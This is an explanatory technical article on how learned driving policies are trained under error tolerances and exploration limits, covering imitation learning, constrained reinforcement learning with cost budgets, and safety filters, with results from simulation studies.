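# Error tolerance and exploration limits in training learned driving policies

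## How a car learns to drive and what counts as an error

A learned driving policy is a function that maps what a car senses to a planned path, or directly to steering and braking. The function is learned from data, whereas older driving software relied on rules that engineers wrote by hand. A policy can learn by copying recorded human driving, or by trying actions and seeing what follows. A wrong action on a public road can kill, so developers and regulators restrict trial and error there. Exploration limits set which untested actions a policy may take while it learns, and where. Error tolerance is the rate and severity of mistakes that people accept from the car in training and in service.

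### The policy and the system around it

When a car has to turn left at a junction, its sensors provide a picture of the scene. The policy turns that picture into a path for the next few seconds, in which the car slows down, lets an oncoming van pass, and curves into the side street. Other components convert the path into wheel angles and brake pressure.

The policy is one part of an automated driving system (ADS). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, since amended) defines an ADS as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes functions on a scale of milliseconds, such as steering to stay in lane, and of seconds, such as choosing a gap in traffic. It also includes watching the road, but not choosing the destination. A car that steers itself while a person has to keep watch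 therefore has no ADS under this definition.

An ADS only has to work within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for. A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one city, by day or night, without snow. If snow starts to fall, the car is outside its ODD, even if it hasn't moved.

Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce recorded human driving. For the left turn, engineers feed the policy camera frames from many recorded left turns and adjust it until its planned path is close to the one the human took. In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy acts without a recorded answer to copy, and a reward signal scores the result (points for completing the turn, a penalty for clipping the kerb). Training then makes the better-scoring actions more likely. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*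 (2026) describes lane following from a single camera as the first success of deep RL (RL with neural networks) in a real car.

### Why copying people is not enough

Competent drivers seldom get into trouble, so recordings of them contain few examples of recovering from it. If a policy trained to imitate those recordings steers slightly too wide, the car ends up slightly off the line the human took, and the next camera frame looks a little different from anything in the recordings. The policy's next steering command is then less reliable, which moves the car further off. Researchers call this compounding error.

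Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. Let ε be the probability that the policy makes a mistake at any one step, measured in situations the human expert reached, and let the drive last T steps. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number would be Tε. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the car somewhere unfamiliar and the policy errs at every step afterwards. The first mistake has a chance of about ε of happening at each of the T steps, and it can lead to up to T more, which gives T²ε. At ten decisions a second, a ten-second turn has 100 steps. If ε is one in a thousand, Tε is 0.1 mistakes and T²ε is 10. Doubling the length of the turn doubles Tε and quadruples T²ε.

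That bound treats each action as either right or wrong, but steering errors vary in size. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that damps out disturbances on its own. The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's data and produces a smooth, deterministic policy. Demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out avoid this worst case, and in the paper's simulations, so did policies that commit to several actions at once.

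More recordings of the same kind do not help much. Ross and colleagues showed this with a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A policy trained only on an expert's laps fell off about as often with many training laps as with a few, because the laps were nearly alike and none included a recovery. They then let the policy drive, had the expert label the right steering for the situations it reached, and retrained it on everything collected so far. They repeated this process, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), and after 15 rounds the kart stopped falling off.

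Current driving models show the same gap. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 269 turns in photorealistic simulators. Four of the six had also been tested on planning from recorded frames, where 86–95% of their planned turns succeeded. When the six models had to drive the turns themselves, they passed 36% on average and the best passed 68%, even though the passing rule was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%. *LaWanle* also measured the drift directly for one model. Inside junctions, that model's plans strayed more than a metre from the human path on 2–3% of frames when it started from the human's positions, and on 12% when it continued from its own.

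In that study, models did much better on whichever simulator their developers had used, so part of the gap may come from unfamiliar simulators. Errors also accumulated less on straight roads than the textbook account suggests. The models mostly steered back after drifting on a straight road, but inside a junction a small heading error often grew. On one of the simulators, four of the policies passed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns. Turning the car by just 4° at the junction entry made three policies fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed.

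Gao and colleagues also retrained a small part of a lane-keeping model that wasn't designed for such turns. Further training on recorded driving raised its pass rate on one simulator from 19% to 51%, and DAgger, which gave it practice in situations it had got itself into, raised the rate to 76%.

DAgger, however, requires letting a policy drive while it is still bad. In a game, the kart reappears on the track after a mistake, but a physical car can crash. To limit this risk, *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026), a study with a small-scale car on an indoor track, allowed only policies with a certificate of stability to collect such data. DAgger also needs an expert to label the data, and *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that labelling by hand limits how far the method scales.

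### Exploration, and 360 random actions an hour

RL does not need the expert, but it can only score actions the policy has tried. A policy that always waits for the oncoming van never learns whether the gap was big enough. To find out, it has to explore, which means taking actions whose outcomes it does not yet know. Sheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExploreVLA* that a driving policy that only copies cannot discover alternative manoeuvres and is brittle where the road differs from the recordings. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls exploration both indispensable and inherently unsafe.

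The simplest way to explore is to follow the current policy most of the time and occasionally act at random. A driving policy that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If 1% of them are random, the car takes 360 random actions an hour, or an average of one every ten seconds. At 50 km/h, that is about one every 140 metres.

Many of these random actions would have almost no effect, since a tenth of a second of odd steering barely moves a car, but that also makes them nearly useless for learning. To learn about a different manoeuvre, the policy has to hold the odd action long enough to matter, which is dangerous. In tests by Gao and colleagues, a wrong plan held for half a second inside a junction left the car turned by 3–6°. Deciding less often does not help either, because random driving for 1% of the time still adds up to 36 seconds per hour.

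Even under the generous assumption that only one random action in 10,000 ends in a crash, the car would crash about every 28 hours of driving. At that rate, someone who drove an hour a day would crash roughly once a month, far more often than people do.

Reducing exploration to one random action an hour would make each hour of driving safer, but collecting a million such actions would then take a million hours. RL needs data on that scale. According to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026), policies often need millions of interactions before they settle, and the collisions and infractions that unconstrained trial and error may cause are unacceptable in deployment. Naive exploration on a road is therefore either too dangerous or too slow, and the remaining options are to constrain exploration, filter it, or do it somewhere other than a road.

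### From a wrong prediction to an injury

"Error" can mean several different events, and readers can infer little about the others from the tolerated rate for one. The table illustrates these events with a car that turns right across a cycle lane.

| Event | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | The system's picture of the scene, or of what comes next, is false | The car expects the cyclist to stop; the cyclist rides on |
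| Unsafe action | The car chooses a manoeuvre that leaves too little margin | It starts the turn |
| Traffic violation | The car breaks a rule of the road | It fails to give way |
| Near miss | Road users almost collide | The cyclist brakes and stops just short of the door |
| Crash | The car hits something or someone, or is hit | The front wheel strikes the door |
| Injury | Someone is hurt | The cyclist breaks a wrist |

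The events often happen in this order, but not always. Driving at the speed limit in thick fog can be legal but unsafe. Crossing a solid line to get round a stalled lorry on an empty road is a violation but may be safe. A car waiting at a red light can be hit from behind without having made an error, and hard braking can hurt a passenger without a crash.

The harm an error causes depends largely on what is near the car. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a policy drifts a metre out of its lane once every 100 hours. On a country road at night, something might be in the way one time in 1,000, so the car would collide once every 100,000 hours. On a busy street, something might be in the way one time in five, so it would collide once every 500 hours. Whether a collision is fatal depends on the car's speed and on whether it hits a parked van or a pedestrian. This is one reason an error rate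 means little without the operational design domain (ODD) in which it was measured.

A policy can make an error even when nothing in the car is broken. The European Commission's regulation defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the end of a component's intended behaviour. A cracked camera is a fault, but a policy can overlook a pedestrian in fog with every part in working order. The regulation covers such cases separately, as hazards from "functional insufficiencies", and gives missed detections as an example. Many typical mistakes of a learned policy are of this kind.

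Near misses are the hardest errors to define, because someone has to decide how close counts as a near miss. A common measure is time to collision, which the Commission defines as the time until impact if nobody changes speed. A car closing at 10 metres a second on a stationary van 20 metres ahead has a time to collision of two seconds. The measure misses some dangers. A car following five metres behind another on a motorway at the same speed has no time to collision, because the gap is not shrinking. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) raises a related concern that each such measure used in training captures only certain kinds of danger.

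People who build tests and rules differ on which events to count as errors. Gao and colleagues failed a model for leaving the road but passed it for running a red light, because they wanted to know whether it could turn. Many RL studies penalise a collision more heavily than a traffic violation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, an entry on a website that catalogues vehicle regulations, summarises a proposal in UN talks to remove collisions from a list of failures to meet driving requirements. The reasons given were that a collision does not in itself breach those requirements and that manufacturers have to report it under another heading anyway.

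### Simulation, the supervised road and driverless service

The consequences of a mistake also depend on where it happens. In simulation, a crash uses some computing time, and a policy can crash as often as its developers' computing budget allows. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, reports billions of miles of simulated driving. The main limit of simulation is its realism. Sheng and colleagues argue that no existing simulator faithfully captures how a traffic scene responds to a car's plan.

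On a supervised road test, the policy's errors happen among real people, but a safety driver can take over, so developers can accept more mistakes from the policy than from the car and driver together. In driverless service, nobody is ready to take over, and the system has to deal with its own errors. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive said that AI in the physical world has no refresh button.

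Miles driven in different settings are not directly comparable. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace driverless experience. Waymo has more of that experience than almost any other company, so it benefits from this claim. But the claim has a plausible basis, because when a safety driver takes over early, nobody learns what the car would have done next.

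### Why the car does not learn on the way to work

Developers describe retraining a robotaxi's driving policy between software versions, rather than having the car learn during each trip. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), RL takes place in a simulator. A separate process uses logs from the real fleet. Software flags poor behaviour in the logs, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and the retrained policy is tested in simulation. The policy reaches the road only after Waymo has cleared it under its safety framework. A car that handles a junction clumsily in the morning will therefore presumably do so again in the afternoon, unless it has received a new version in between.

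Comma.ai's openpilot, a driver-assistance product and so not an ADS, follows a similar pattern. *openpilot 0.10* announces a newly trained driving model as part of a numbered release. A fixed version may soon be replaced, though. According to a talk summary from MLOps Community, a group for machine-learning engineers, the self-driving truck company Kodiak releases software to its fleet about 30 times a day. That figure covers software in general, and new driving models may be much rarer.

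Regulators expect fixed versions too. According to a UN document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not train further in the field, and retraining creates a new version that needs validating afresh. *EvoPSF* (2025) instead proposes a driving model that updates itself on the road, because a model trained offline can do much worse in scenes missing from its training data. The objection is that such a car runs an untested policy after its first update.

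## Limiting the expected cost of mistakes during learning

A developer can limit exploration by setting a cost budget, which is the average amount of unsafe behaviour allowed during training. The policy may still try unfamiliar actions, some of which may end in a crash. Training corrects the policy for unsafe behaviour only when its average cost exceeds the budget.

### Two scores instead of one

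Ordinary RL gives each drive a single score, the total reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the car is in some state (its own position and speed, and those of everything nearby), the policy picks an action, and the next state depends only on the current state and that action, partly by chance. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second score, the total cost, and a limit on its average:

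maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) and J_C(π) are its average reward and cost per drive, and d is the budget. For a left turn, the reward might be 1 for completing the turn, and the cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If d is 0.01, the constraint rules out every policy that crashes on more than one turn in 100, whatever its reward. The best policy is the one with the highest reward among those that remain. A CMDP can also have several costs, each with its own budget, such as one for collisions and one for leaving the road.

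Most methods discount future costs, weighting a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. At ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a crash ten seconds ahead counts 37% as much as an immediate one. A budget on discounted cost is therefore somewhat laxer than the same budget on undiscounted cost.

The best permitted policy also tends to sit at the cost limit, because faster driving usually earns more reward and carries more risk. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found this with simulated robots, whose average cost in the simpler tasks settled almost exactly at the limit, d. Anyone who sets a budget of one crash in 100 turns should therefore expect about that many crashes.

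### A price that rises while the budget is exceeded

The Lagrangian method solves this problem by putting a price on cost. It combines the two scores into one, J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where the multiplier λ is the price and is never negative. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The current policy drives a batch of episodes, and the software measures its average cost.
2. The software changes λ by α(J_C − d), where α sets how fast the price moves. The price goes up if the policy was over budget and down if it was under, but never below zero.
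3. The software adjusts the policy to earn more reward minus λ times cost.

Suppose the crash budget d is 0.01 per episode, the step size α is 100 and the penalty weight λ starts at 0. If the first batch has 0.05 crashes per episode, λ rises by 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) to 4. With this higher penalty, the policy crashes less, but the next batch still has 0.03 crashes per episode, so λ rises to 6. A third batch with 0.005 crashes per episode is under budget, so λ falls to 5.5. Ideally, λ settles where the policy just meets the budget.

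The penalty weight λ increases only after the policy has exceeded its cost limit, so the correction can come late. In one experiment by Achiam and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. It roughly kept to its cost limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. The λ that had restrained a slow robot was then too low for a fast one, and the cost rose sharply. The same could happen to a driving policy when it first learns to overtake. Starting with a high λ is safer but can reduce reward. With λ at 1,000 from the outset, a simpler robot kept to its limit but could earn substantially less.

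### A budget against a fixed crash penalty

A developer could instead subtract a fixed number of points for each crash, which amounts to keeping the multiplier λ constant. In many problems some fixed penalty would produce the same trade-off as the budget, but nobody knows it in advance. Achiam and colleagues tried several with the four-legged robot. With a penalty of 1, the robot largely ignored the zone and incurred very high costs, while with a penalty of 5, it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward. A budget is also easier to discuss, because people can debate whether one crash in 100 turns is acceptable, whereas a penalty of 5 is hard to interpret outside the software.

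The designer must still decide how each unsafe event counts against the budget. The driving experiments in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* first assigned a higher cost to collisions than to lesser violations. The car then learned to drive off the road, which had a lower cost, instead of learning how to avoid the collision. The final version assigned the same cost to every unsafe event.

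### Keeping to the budget in every round

The Lagrangian method aims to meet the budget only at the end of training. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to stay near the budget in every round, and much later work builds on their method. In each round, CPO collects drives with the current policy and estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change with the highest predicted reward, provided that the predicted cost stays within d and the new policy stays close to the old one. If no such change exists, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. It recalculates the weight on cost in each round, so the weight does not lag behind changes in the policy's behaviour.

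The prediction can be wrong, because a changed policy gets into situations that the old one did not. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. After an update, the expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the permitted distance between the old and new policies, and ε is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any one state. The formula is reassuring in form, but the last factor is large. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it comes to d + 1,400ε. If ε is only 0.01, the new policy's cost could exceed the budget by 14. When the cost is 1 for a crash that ends the drive, no policy can cost more than 1 per drive anyway, so the bound rules nothing out.

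In practice, CPO did much better than its bound. In the robot tasks it stayed close to the budget for most of training, while the Lagrangian method often overshot. But these were simulated robots without traffic, and their costs were frequent enough to measure. The proof also assumes that the first policy already meets the budget, which an untrained driving policy would not do.

### Rare crashes drown the learning signal

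A policy fit for the road rarely crashes, which makes crashes hard to learn from. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) analysed this problem for a fixed crash penalty in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Suppose a drive ends in a crash with probability p and then scores −r, while every other drive scores between −1 and 1. Crashes lower the average score by pr, which is only 0.001 if p is one in a million and r is 1,000. Training would then favour a reckless way of overtaking that caused these crashes but otherwise added 0.01 to the average score. For crashes to weigh about as much as everything else, pr has to be around 1, so r has to be on the order of 1/p, here a million.

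A penalty that large gives the scores a very high variance, roughly pr², which is 1/p when r is 1/p. With p at one in a million, the standard deviation is 1,000, while the differences between ordinary drives are at most 2. Estimating the average score to within 0.1 would take about 100 million drives. Improving the policy is even harder, because it requires estimating how the average changes with each small adjustment. Nearly every batch of drives contains no crash and makes reckless driving look good. When a crash does occur, its penalty outweighs the scores of all the other drives.

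Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that if the probability of a crash on each drive is p, a learner needs about 1/p drives on average to see one crash. They suggest a target of one in a billion for p. Subtracting a typical score from each result is a standard remedy for noisy scores, but they argue that it would not help enough here because the typical score would be just as hard to estimate.

The problem remains when a budget replaces the penalty. The multiplier has to increase until it outweighs the gain from recklessness, and it then has the same function as r. The software also has to measure the average cost, which requires crashes to count. Experiments in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* support this. In robot navigation tasks with infrequent costs, the learner underestimated its future cost early on and exceeded the budget in both training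 and testing. The paper concludes that in these tasks the underestimate mattered more than how the robot explored.

One response is to penalize danger as well as crashes, which gives a more frequent signal. Achiam and colleagues added the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, and their robots stayed closer to the true cost limit. But the measure of danger has to match the real danger. In the 2026 experiments, using time to collision as a cost for simulated cars sped up learning at first but produced a worse final policy than training on crashes and other unsafe events alone.

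Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues enforced safety entirely outside the learned policy. The policy learns only what to aim for, such as a target speed, a position in the lane and which cars to let in. A hand-coded planner then looks for a path that serves these aims without breaking fixed safety rules. They tried this in a simulated merge where cars from both sides have to cross over, and described the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

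The figure of 1/p drives also holds only if dangerous scenes are as rare as in ordinary traffic. In a simulator, developers can start drives moments before a likely crash, which raises p. They have no acceptable way to start drives like that on a public road.

### What a budget of 0.01 allows

If each episode is one mile long and the cost counts crashes, a budget of 0.01 allows an average of one crash every 100 miles, or 10,000 per million miles. Human drivers have about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles, although the figure depends on the roads and how crashes are counted. A policy that used its whole budget would therefore crash about 2,500 times as often. Some of its crashes would be too minor for anyone to report, but that could hardly account for such a large difference.

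To match the human figure, d would have to be 0.000004, or one crash in 250,000 episodes. Training can hardly enforce a budget that small. If the software updated the multiplier after every 10,000 episodes, a policy exactly at the human rate would have no crashes in 96% of those batches, and the multiplier would fall slightly each time. A single crash in a batch would put the measured rate at 25 times the budget, and the multiplier would jump. Neither result would be much evidence of how safe the policy is. Reliable estimates would take millions of miles of driving for each of the many updates in training.

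### An average over drives, or a limit at every moment

Even when cost is measured perfectly, the budget limits only its average. For example, if 1% of drives take place in fog, a policy that crashes on 1% of drives whatever the conditions has the same expected cost, 0.01 crashes per drive, as one that crashes on every drive in fog and never otherwise. A CMDP treats the two as equally safe, but a passenger who sets off in fog has a 1% chance of crashing under the first policy and is certain to crash under the second.

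Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, distinguish cumulative constraints from instantaneous ones. A cumulative constraint limits the average total cost of a drive. An instantaneous constraint requires every action to be safe. For example, a system can enforce this by replacing a risky action with the nearest one that keeps the car out of any area a neighbouring vehicle could reach. Only a cumulative constraint lets a policy offset a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre with many quiet miles.

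In theory, a budget of zero turns a limit on average cost into a ban on any cost, because costs that can't be negative average zero only if the policy practically never incurs them. But other drivers can hit a car that has done nothing wrong, so in real traffic perhaps no policy could meet a budget of zero collisions. Even if one did, no finite number of crash-free drives would prove it.

Some intermediate designs estimate cost from the worst part of the range of possible outcomes instead of the whole range, which would count against the policy that always crashes in fog. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, keep the usual limit on expected cost and add a short-term constraint. They argue that methods with only an expected-cost limit guarantee safety after training has converged but neglect it before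 then. In their design, a second neural network checks whether the car's next few states will all be safe, judged by speed, time to collision and heading, and a second multiplier raises the penalty when they are not. This makes training react to immediate danger, but the car can still take a dangerous action before the penalty rises.

Rong and colleagues raise a different objection, that methods often use the same fixed cost function in every situation. A car going straight may get the same cost whether the car beside it is also going straight or is about to turn across its path. *Brain-SAD* predicts how the scene will develop and uses the predicted danger to adjust the constraints. In mild danger it relies on a cumulative cost, and in an emergency it switches to a limit on the immediate action.

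### How often constrained policies still crashed

Three recent sets of experiments show how much the methods have progressed. All three took place only in simulation, and their crash rates are far above what is acceptable on a road.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya, in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (December 2025), tested whether a policy learns more safely when given a forecast of its own mistakes. They trained a small network to predict how many steps remain until the next collision or departure from the road, up to 60 steps ahead, and gave the prediction to the policy along with its sensor readings. The MetaDrive simulator replayed traffic from two datasets of real driving, Waymo's Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan, with other vehicles that reacted to the car. They trained policies with five constrained-learning algorithms, including CPO, on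 5,000 scenes from each dataset, with and without the forecast, and then tested them on 1,000 new scenes.

The forecast lowered the average cost for four of the five algorithms on the Waymo scenes and for three on nuPlan. But for one algorithm on nuPlan, it raised the average cost from 2.49 to 5.17, where each step with a collision or off the road adds 2. The most consistent gains came with an algorithm called P3O, which left the road in 9% of Waymo scenes with the forecast and 12% without it. On nuPlan the figures were 8% and 14%. The Waymo scenes average about 130 metres of driving, so 9% is roughly one departure per mile. Part of that may be an artefact, since replays of the recorded human drives also left the road in 2% of the Waymo scenes.

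The averages in these results also hide wide variation between scenes. P3O with the forecast had an average cost of 1.25 on the Waymo scenes but a standard deviation of 5.57, so a small share of scenes accounted for much of the cost. Low costs also did not carry over reliably from one dataset to the other. One algorithm without the forecast had an average cost of 2.49 on nuPlan when trained on nuPlan, and 9.70 when trained on Waymo scenes. A cost budget applies to the mix of situations in which the policy trained, so the policy can exceed it when the operational design domain (ODD) changes.

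In March 2026, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* presented a method for limiting cost during exploration. The method learns from stored experience, including drives by earlier versions of the policy, so it needs less new data. It explores by shifting each action towards options that might earn more reward than expected. When the estimated cost is over the limit, it removes the part of the shift that would raise the cost further. It also shortens the shift if the full length would break the limit.

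The driving test used the SMARTS simulator and three tasks: overtaking on a two-lane highway, and left turns at a crossroads and a T-junction, both without traffic lights. Each unsafe event had a cost of 10 and the limit was 0.01 per episode, which corresponds to one event in 1,000 drives. The researchers expected the policy to exceed this limit throughout training and set it low to push the cost down as far as possible. They also switched off the part of the method that adjusts exploration to recent costs, because it would have stopped exploration altogether.

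After training, the policy drove 2,000 test episodes per task. It crashed or left the road 103 times when overtaking, 14 times at the crossroads and 21 times at the T-junction, where the limit would have allowed two. The overtaking result is partly due to the simulator, in which other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling. A rival method had nearly the same number of overtaking collisions but failed to finish in time on 887 of the 2,000 drives.

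Training was much more dangerous than testing. The new method had between 1,123 and 1,794 unsafe events per task while it collected data. The car made a decision every quarter of a second, so each task involved about 35 hours of simulated driving, with an unsafe event every one to two minutes. Another method, CAL, had fewer unsafe events in training on all three tasks but more in the tests afterwards. So the policy that is safest after training may have been more dangerous to train. Training took so long that the researchers ran each method only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

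The third set comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, June 2026), which compared a Lagrangian method with two others, one that uses a fixed crash penalty and one that blocks unsafe actions. In the tests, which ran in the CARLA simulator, the car drove at no more than 10 metres a second and received the exact positions of other vehicles from the software instead of from sensors. In half of the tests, nearby cars sometimes cut in on purpose. The table gives the percentage of drives without a collision.

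| Task | Lagrangian, during training | Lagrangian, after training | Fixed penalty, after training | Blocked actions, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane driving | 89.5 | 96.9 | 8.6 | 100 |
| Merging | 84.6 | 57.1 | 97.3 | 100 |
| Exiting | 18.6 | 40.0 | 62.1 | 100 |
| Two-lane driving, with cut-ins | 79.2 | 37.9 | 5.0 | 92.9 |
| Merging, with cut-ins | 5.7 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 95.4 |
| Exiting, with cut-ins | 43.1 | 64.2 | 27.5 | 92.7 |

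The Lagrangian method did far better than the fixed penalty in ordinary two-lane driving but worse in ordinary merging and exiting, so a budget does not always work better than a penalty in practice. Even the method's best result, collisions on 3.1% of drives, is poor by road standards. Each drive lasted at most 40 seconds and covered at most 400 metres, so this rate amounts to at least one collision about every eight miles.

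Yan and colleagues developed the action-blocking method and compared it with the Lagrangian method, which another team might have tuned better. The gap during training is still hard to dismiss. The policy with blocked actions had no training collisions on any of the six tasks, while the Lagrangian policy crashed on at least a tenth of its training drives in every task. After training, the car that had learned with blocking still collided on 5–7% of its drives when other drivers cut in.

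## Filters that stop unsafe actions before the car takes them

A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any it cannot verify as safe. The filter has to stop every dangerous action, whereas a cost budget limits only average harm. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) requires the car to avoid every failure state, at all times, with probability 1.

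During training, a filter lets the policy explore only among actions that pass its check. The check can stay the same even though the policy changes with every update. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts filtering, which only has to check the car's current situation, with verifying the policy in advance. Developers verifying in advance would have to check every traffic situation the car might meet, and start again after each update.

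### Masking, replacing and projecting

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) calls such a filter a shield and describes two places for it. A shield in front of the policy supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, while a shield behind the policy overwrites the chosen action if it is unsafe. For example, if a car is following a lorry and the check passes any acceleration up to 0.5 m/s², the first shield would offer the policy only those accelerations, and the second would overwrite a choice of 2 m/s². *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods into three forms.

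- Masking removes the unsafe options before the policy chooses, so the policy has to pick something no higher than 0.5.
- Replacement swaps the unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it, such as braking, or a safe action picked at random.
- Projection finds the safe action nearest to the proposed one, here exactly 0.5.

Masking suits a small set of actions, such as "wait" or "go", because the software can check every one. Projection suits steering and braking, which vary continuously, but it moves every rejected action to the edge of the safe range, so the policy practices disproportionately often there. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, projection and replacement on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone. No filtered learner broke the safety limits, while unfiltered learners still broke them after training had converged. Replacement, the easiest of the three to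 build, earned the most reward on average.

In all three forms, the check may reject an action that is in fact safe, but it must never pass an unsafe one.

### A stopping path prepared in advance

An action can make a collision unavoidable without causing one immediately. A car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, so if it is 24 metres from a stationary van, it can no longer stop in time. A filter therefore has to check whether the car would still have a safe manoeuvre available after the proposed action.

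The filter approves an action only if every state it could lead to also has a verified safe action. If the car starts in a state with at least one verified action, it therefore never runs out of them. In practice, the software usually meets this condition by calculating a fail-safe plan, which is a path to a standstill or to a safe following distance, before the car carries out the policy's proposal. If the next check finds no new safe plan or takes too long, the car follows the plan it already has. A bad proposal from the policy then delays the car instead of causing a crash, although stopping in a motorway lane has dangers of its own.

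### Verifying a motorway manoeuvre

Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, built a filter of this kind at the Technical University of Munich. The policy proposes two seconds of acceleration and steering, and the software goes through these steps every 0.4 seconds:

1. It calculates every position that each other vehicle could occupy in the next two seconds, instead of only the most likely one. The calculation allows for acceleration or braking of up to 11.5 m/s² and for some speeding. It rules out reversing and entering forbidden lanes, and it assumes that certain vehicles keep a safe distance from the car.
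2. It finds end states from which the car could stay safe indefinitely. In these states, the car could still stop if the vehicle ahead made an emergency stop, and the vehicle behind would have enough room to do the same.
3. It calculates everywhere the car itself could get to, subtracts the space that others could occupy, and joins what remains into corridors that lead to a safe end state.
4. It looks for the path inside a corridor that is closest to the policy's proposal. This is a projection, carried out first for speed and then for steering.
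5. If no such path exists, the car continues on the last verified path. If that path runs out too, an emergency routine brakes or accelerates as hard as possible.

Wang and Althoff tested the filter in simulation on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, which they cut into 2,816 scenes of 40 seconds. In each scene they removed one recorded car and gave its starting point and destination to the policy. They first stress-tested the filter with random actions. The car reached its destination in 24% of scenes and ran out of time in 47%. In 12% it was in a collision, and Wang and Althoff attribute all of these collisions to other vehicles. In the remaining 18%, the filter found no safe path from the starting point.

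They then dropped most of the scenes with no safe start and trained a policy with the filter in place. That policy caused no collisions and never left the road during training. A policy without the filter crashed or left the road almost every time during the first third of training and took much longer to learn.

The 12% may not carry over to real traffic, because the other cars presumably replayed their recorded movements and could not brake for a car that was behaving at random. Real drivers would have avoided some of these collisions. The full check was also too slow, taking 473 milliseconds on average on a server when there were only 400 milliseconds between plans. Wang and Althoff expect to speed it up by removing the slower Python parts of the program.

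They also tested an earlier filter from Wang (2022), *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*. A control barrier function measures how far the car is from the edge of the safe region, and the filter limits how fast that margin may shrink. Wang's version assumes that, at worst, the vehicles ahead brake fully in their own lanes. This assumption was good enough for plans of 0.4 seconds. Over a full second, the filter did not account for a car that changed lanes, and the share of unsafe outcomes rose as the plans got longer.

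### Waiting for a gap at a junction

Calculating every possible movement takes time and can leave little free space. A filter can instead predict a single movement and add a margin around it. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) used this approach in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* for a turn at a junction without signs. Their policy could wait or go with one of three accelerations. The filter assumed that each approaching car would keep its speed, and placed a two-metre margin around the car's predicted position that grew for predictions further ahead. It then masked any acceleration that was predicted to bring the policy's own car inside one of these margins. If all three accelerations were masked, the car waited.

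Each policy trained on 20,000 simulated turns, and Isele and colleagues recorded no collisions during training. One policy learned to keep its distance from other cars and another learned to make them brake less, so the filter still allowed the policies to learn different behaviors. The learned policies did much better than a fixed rule with a larger safety margin. But the policy that kept its distance failed more often to turn within the 20 seconds allowed, and a higher penalty for running out of time only partly corrected this. Isele and colleagues also tried that policy on a real car at a T-junction in Mountain View, California.

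The proven guarantee is much weaker than the results in simulation. The chance that a vehicle strays more than κ standard deviations towards the car is at most 1/(2κ²). In the paper's example κ is 7.6, which gives a limit of 0.9% for one vehicle and about 4% for five. Even this guarantee assumes that drivers follow the measured pattern and do not deliberately cause trouble.

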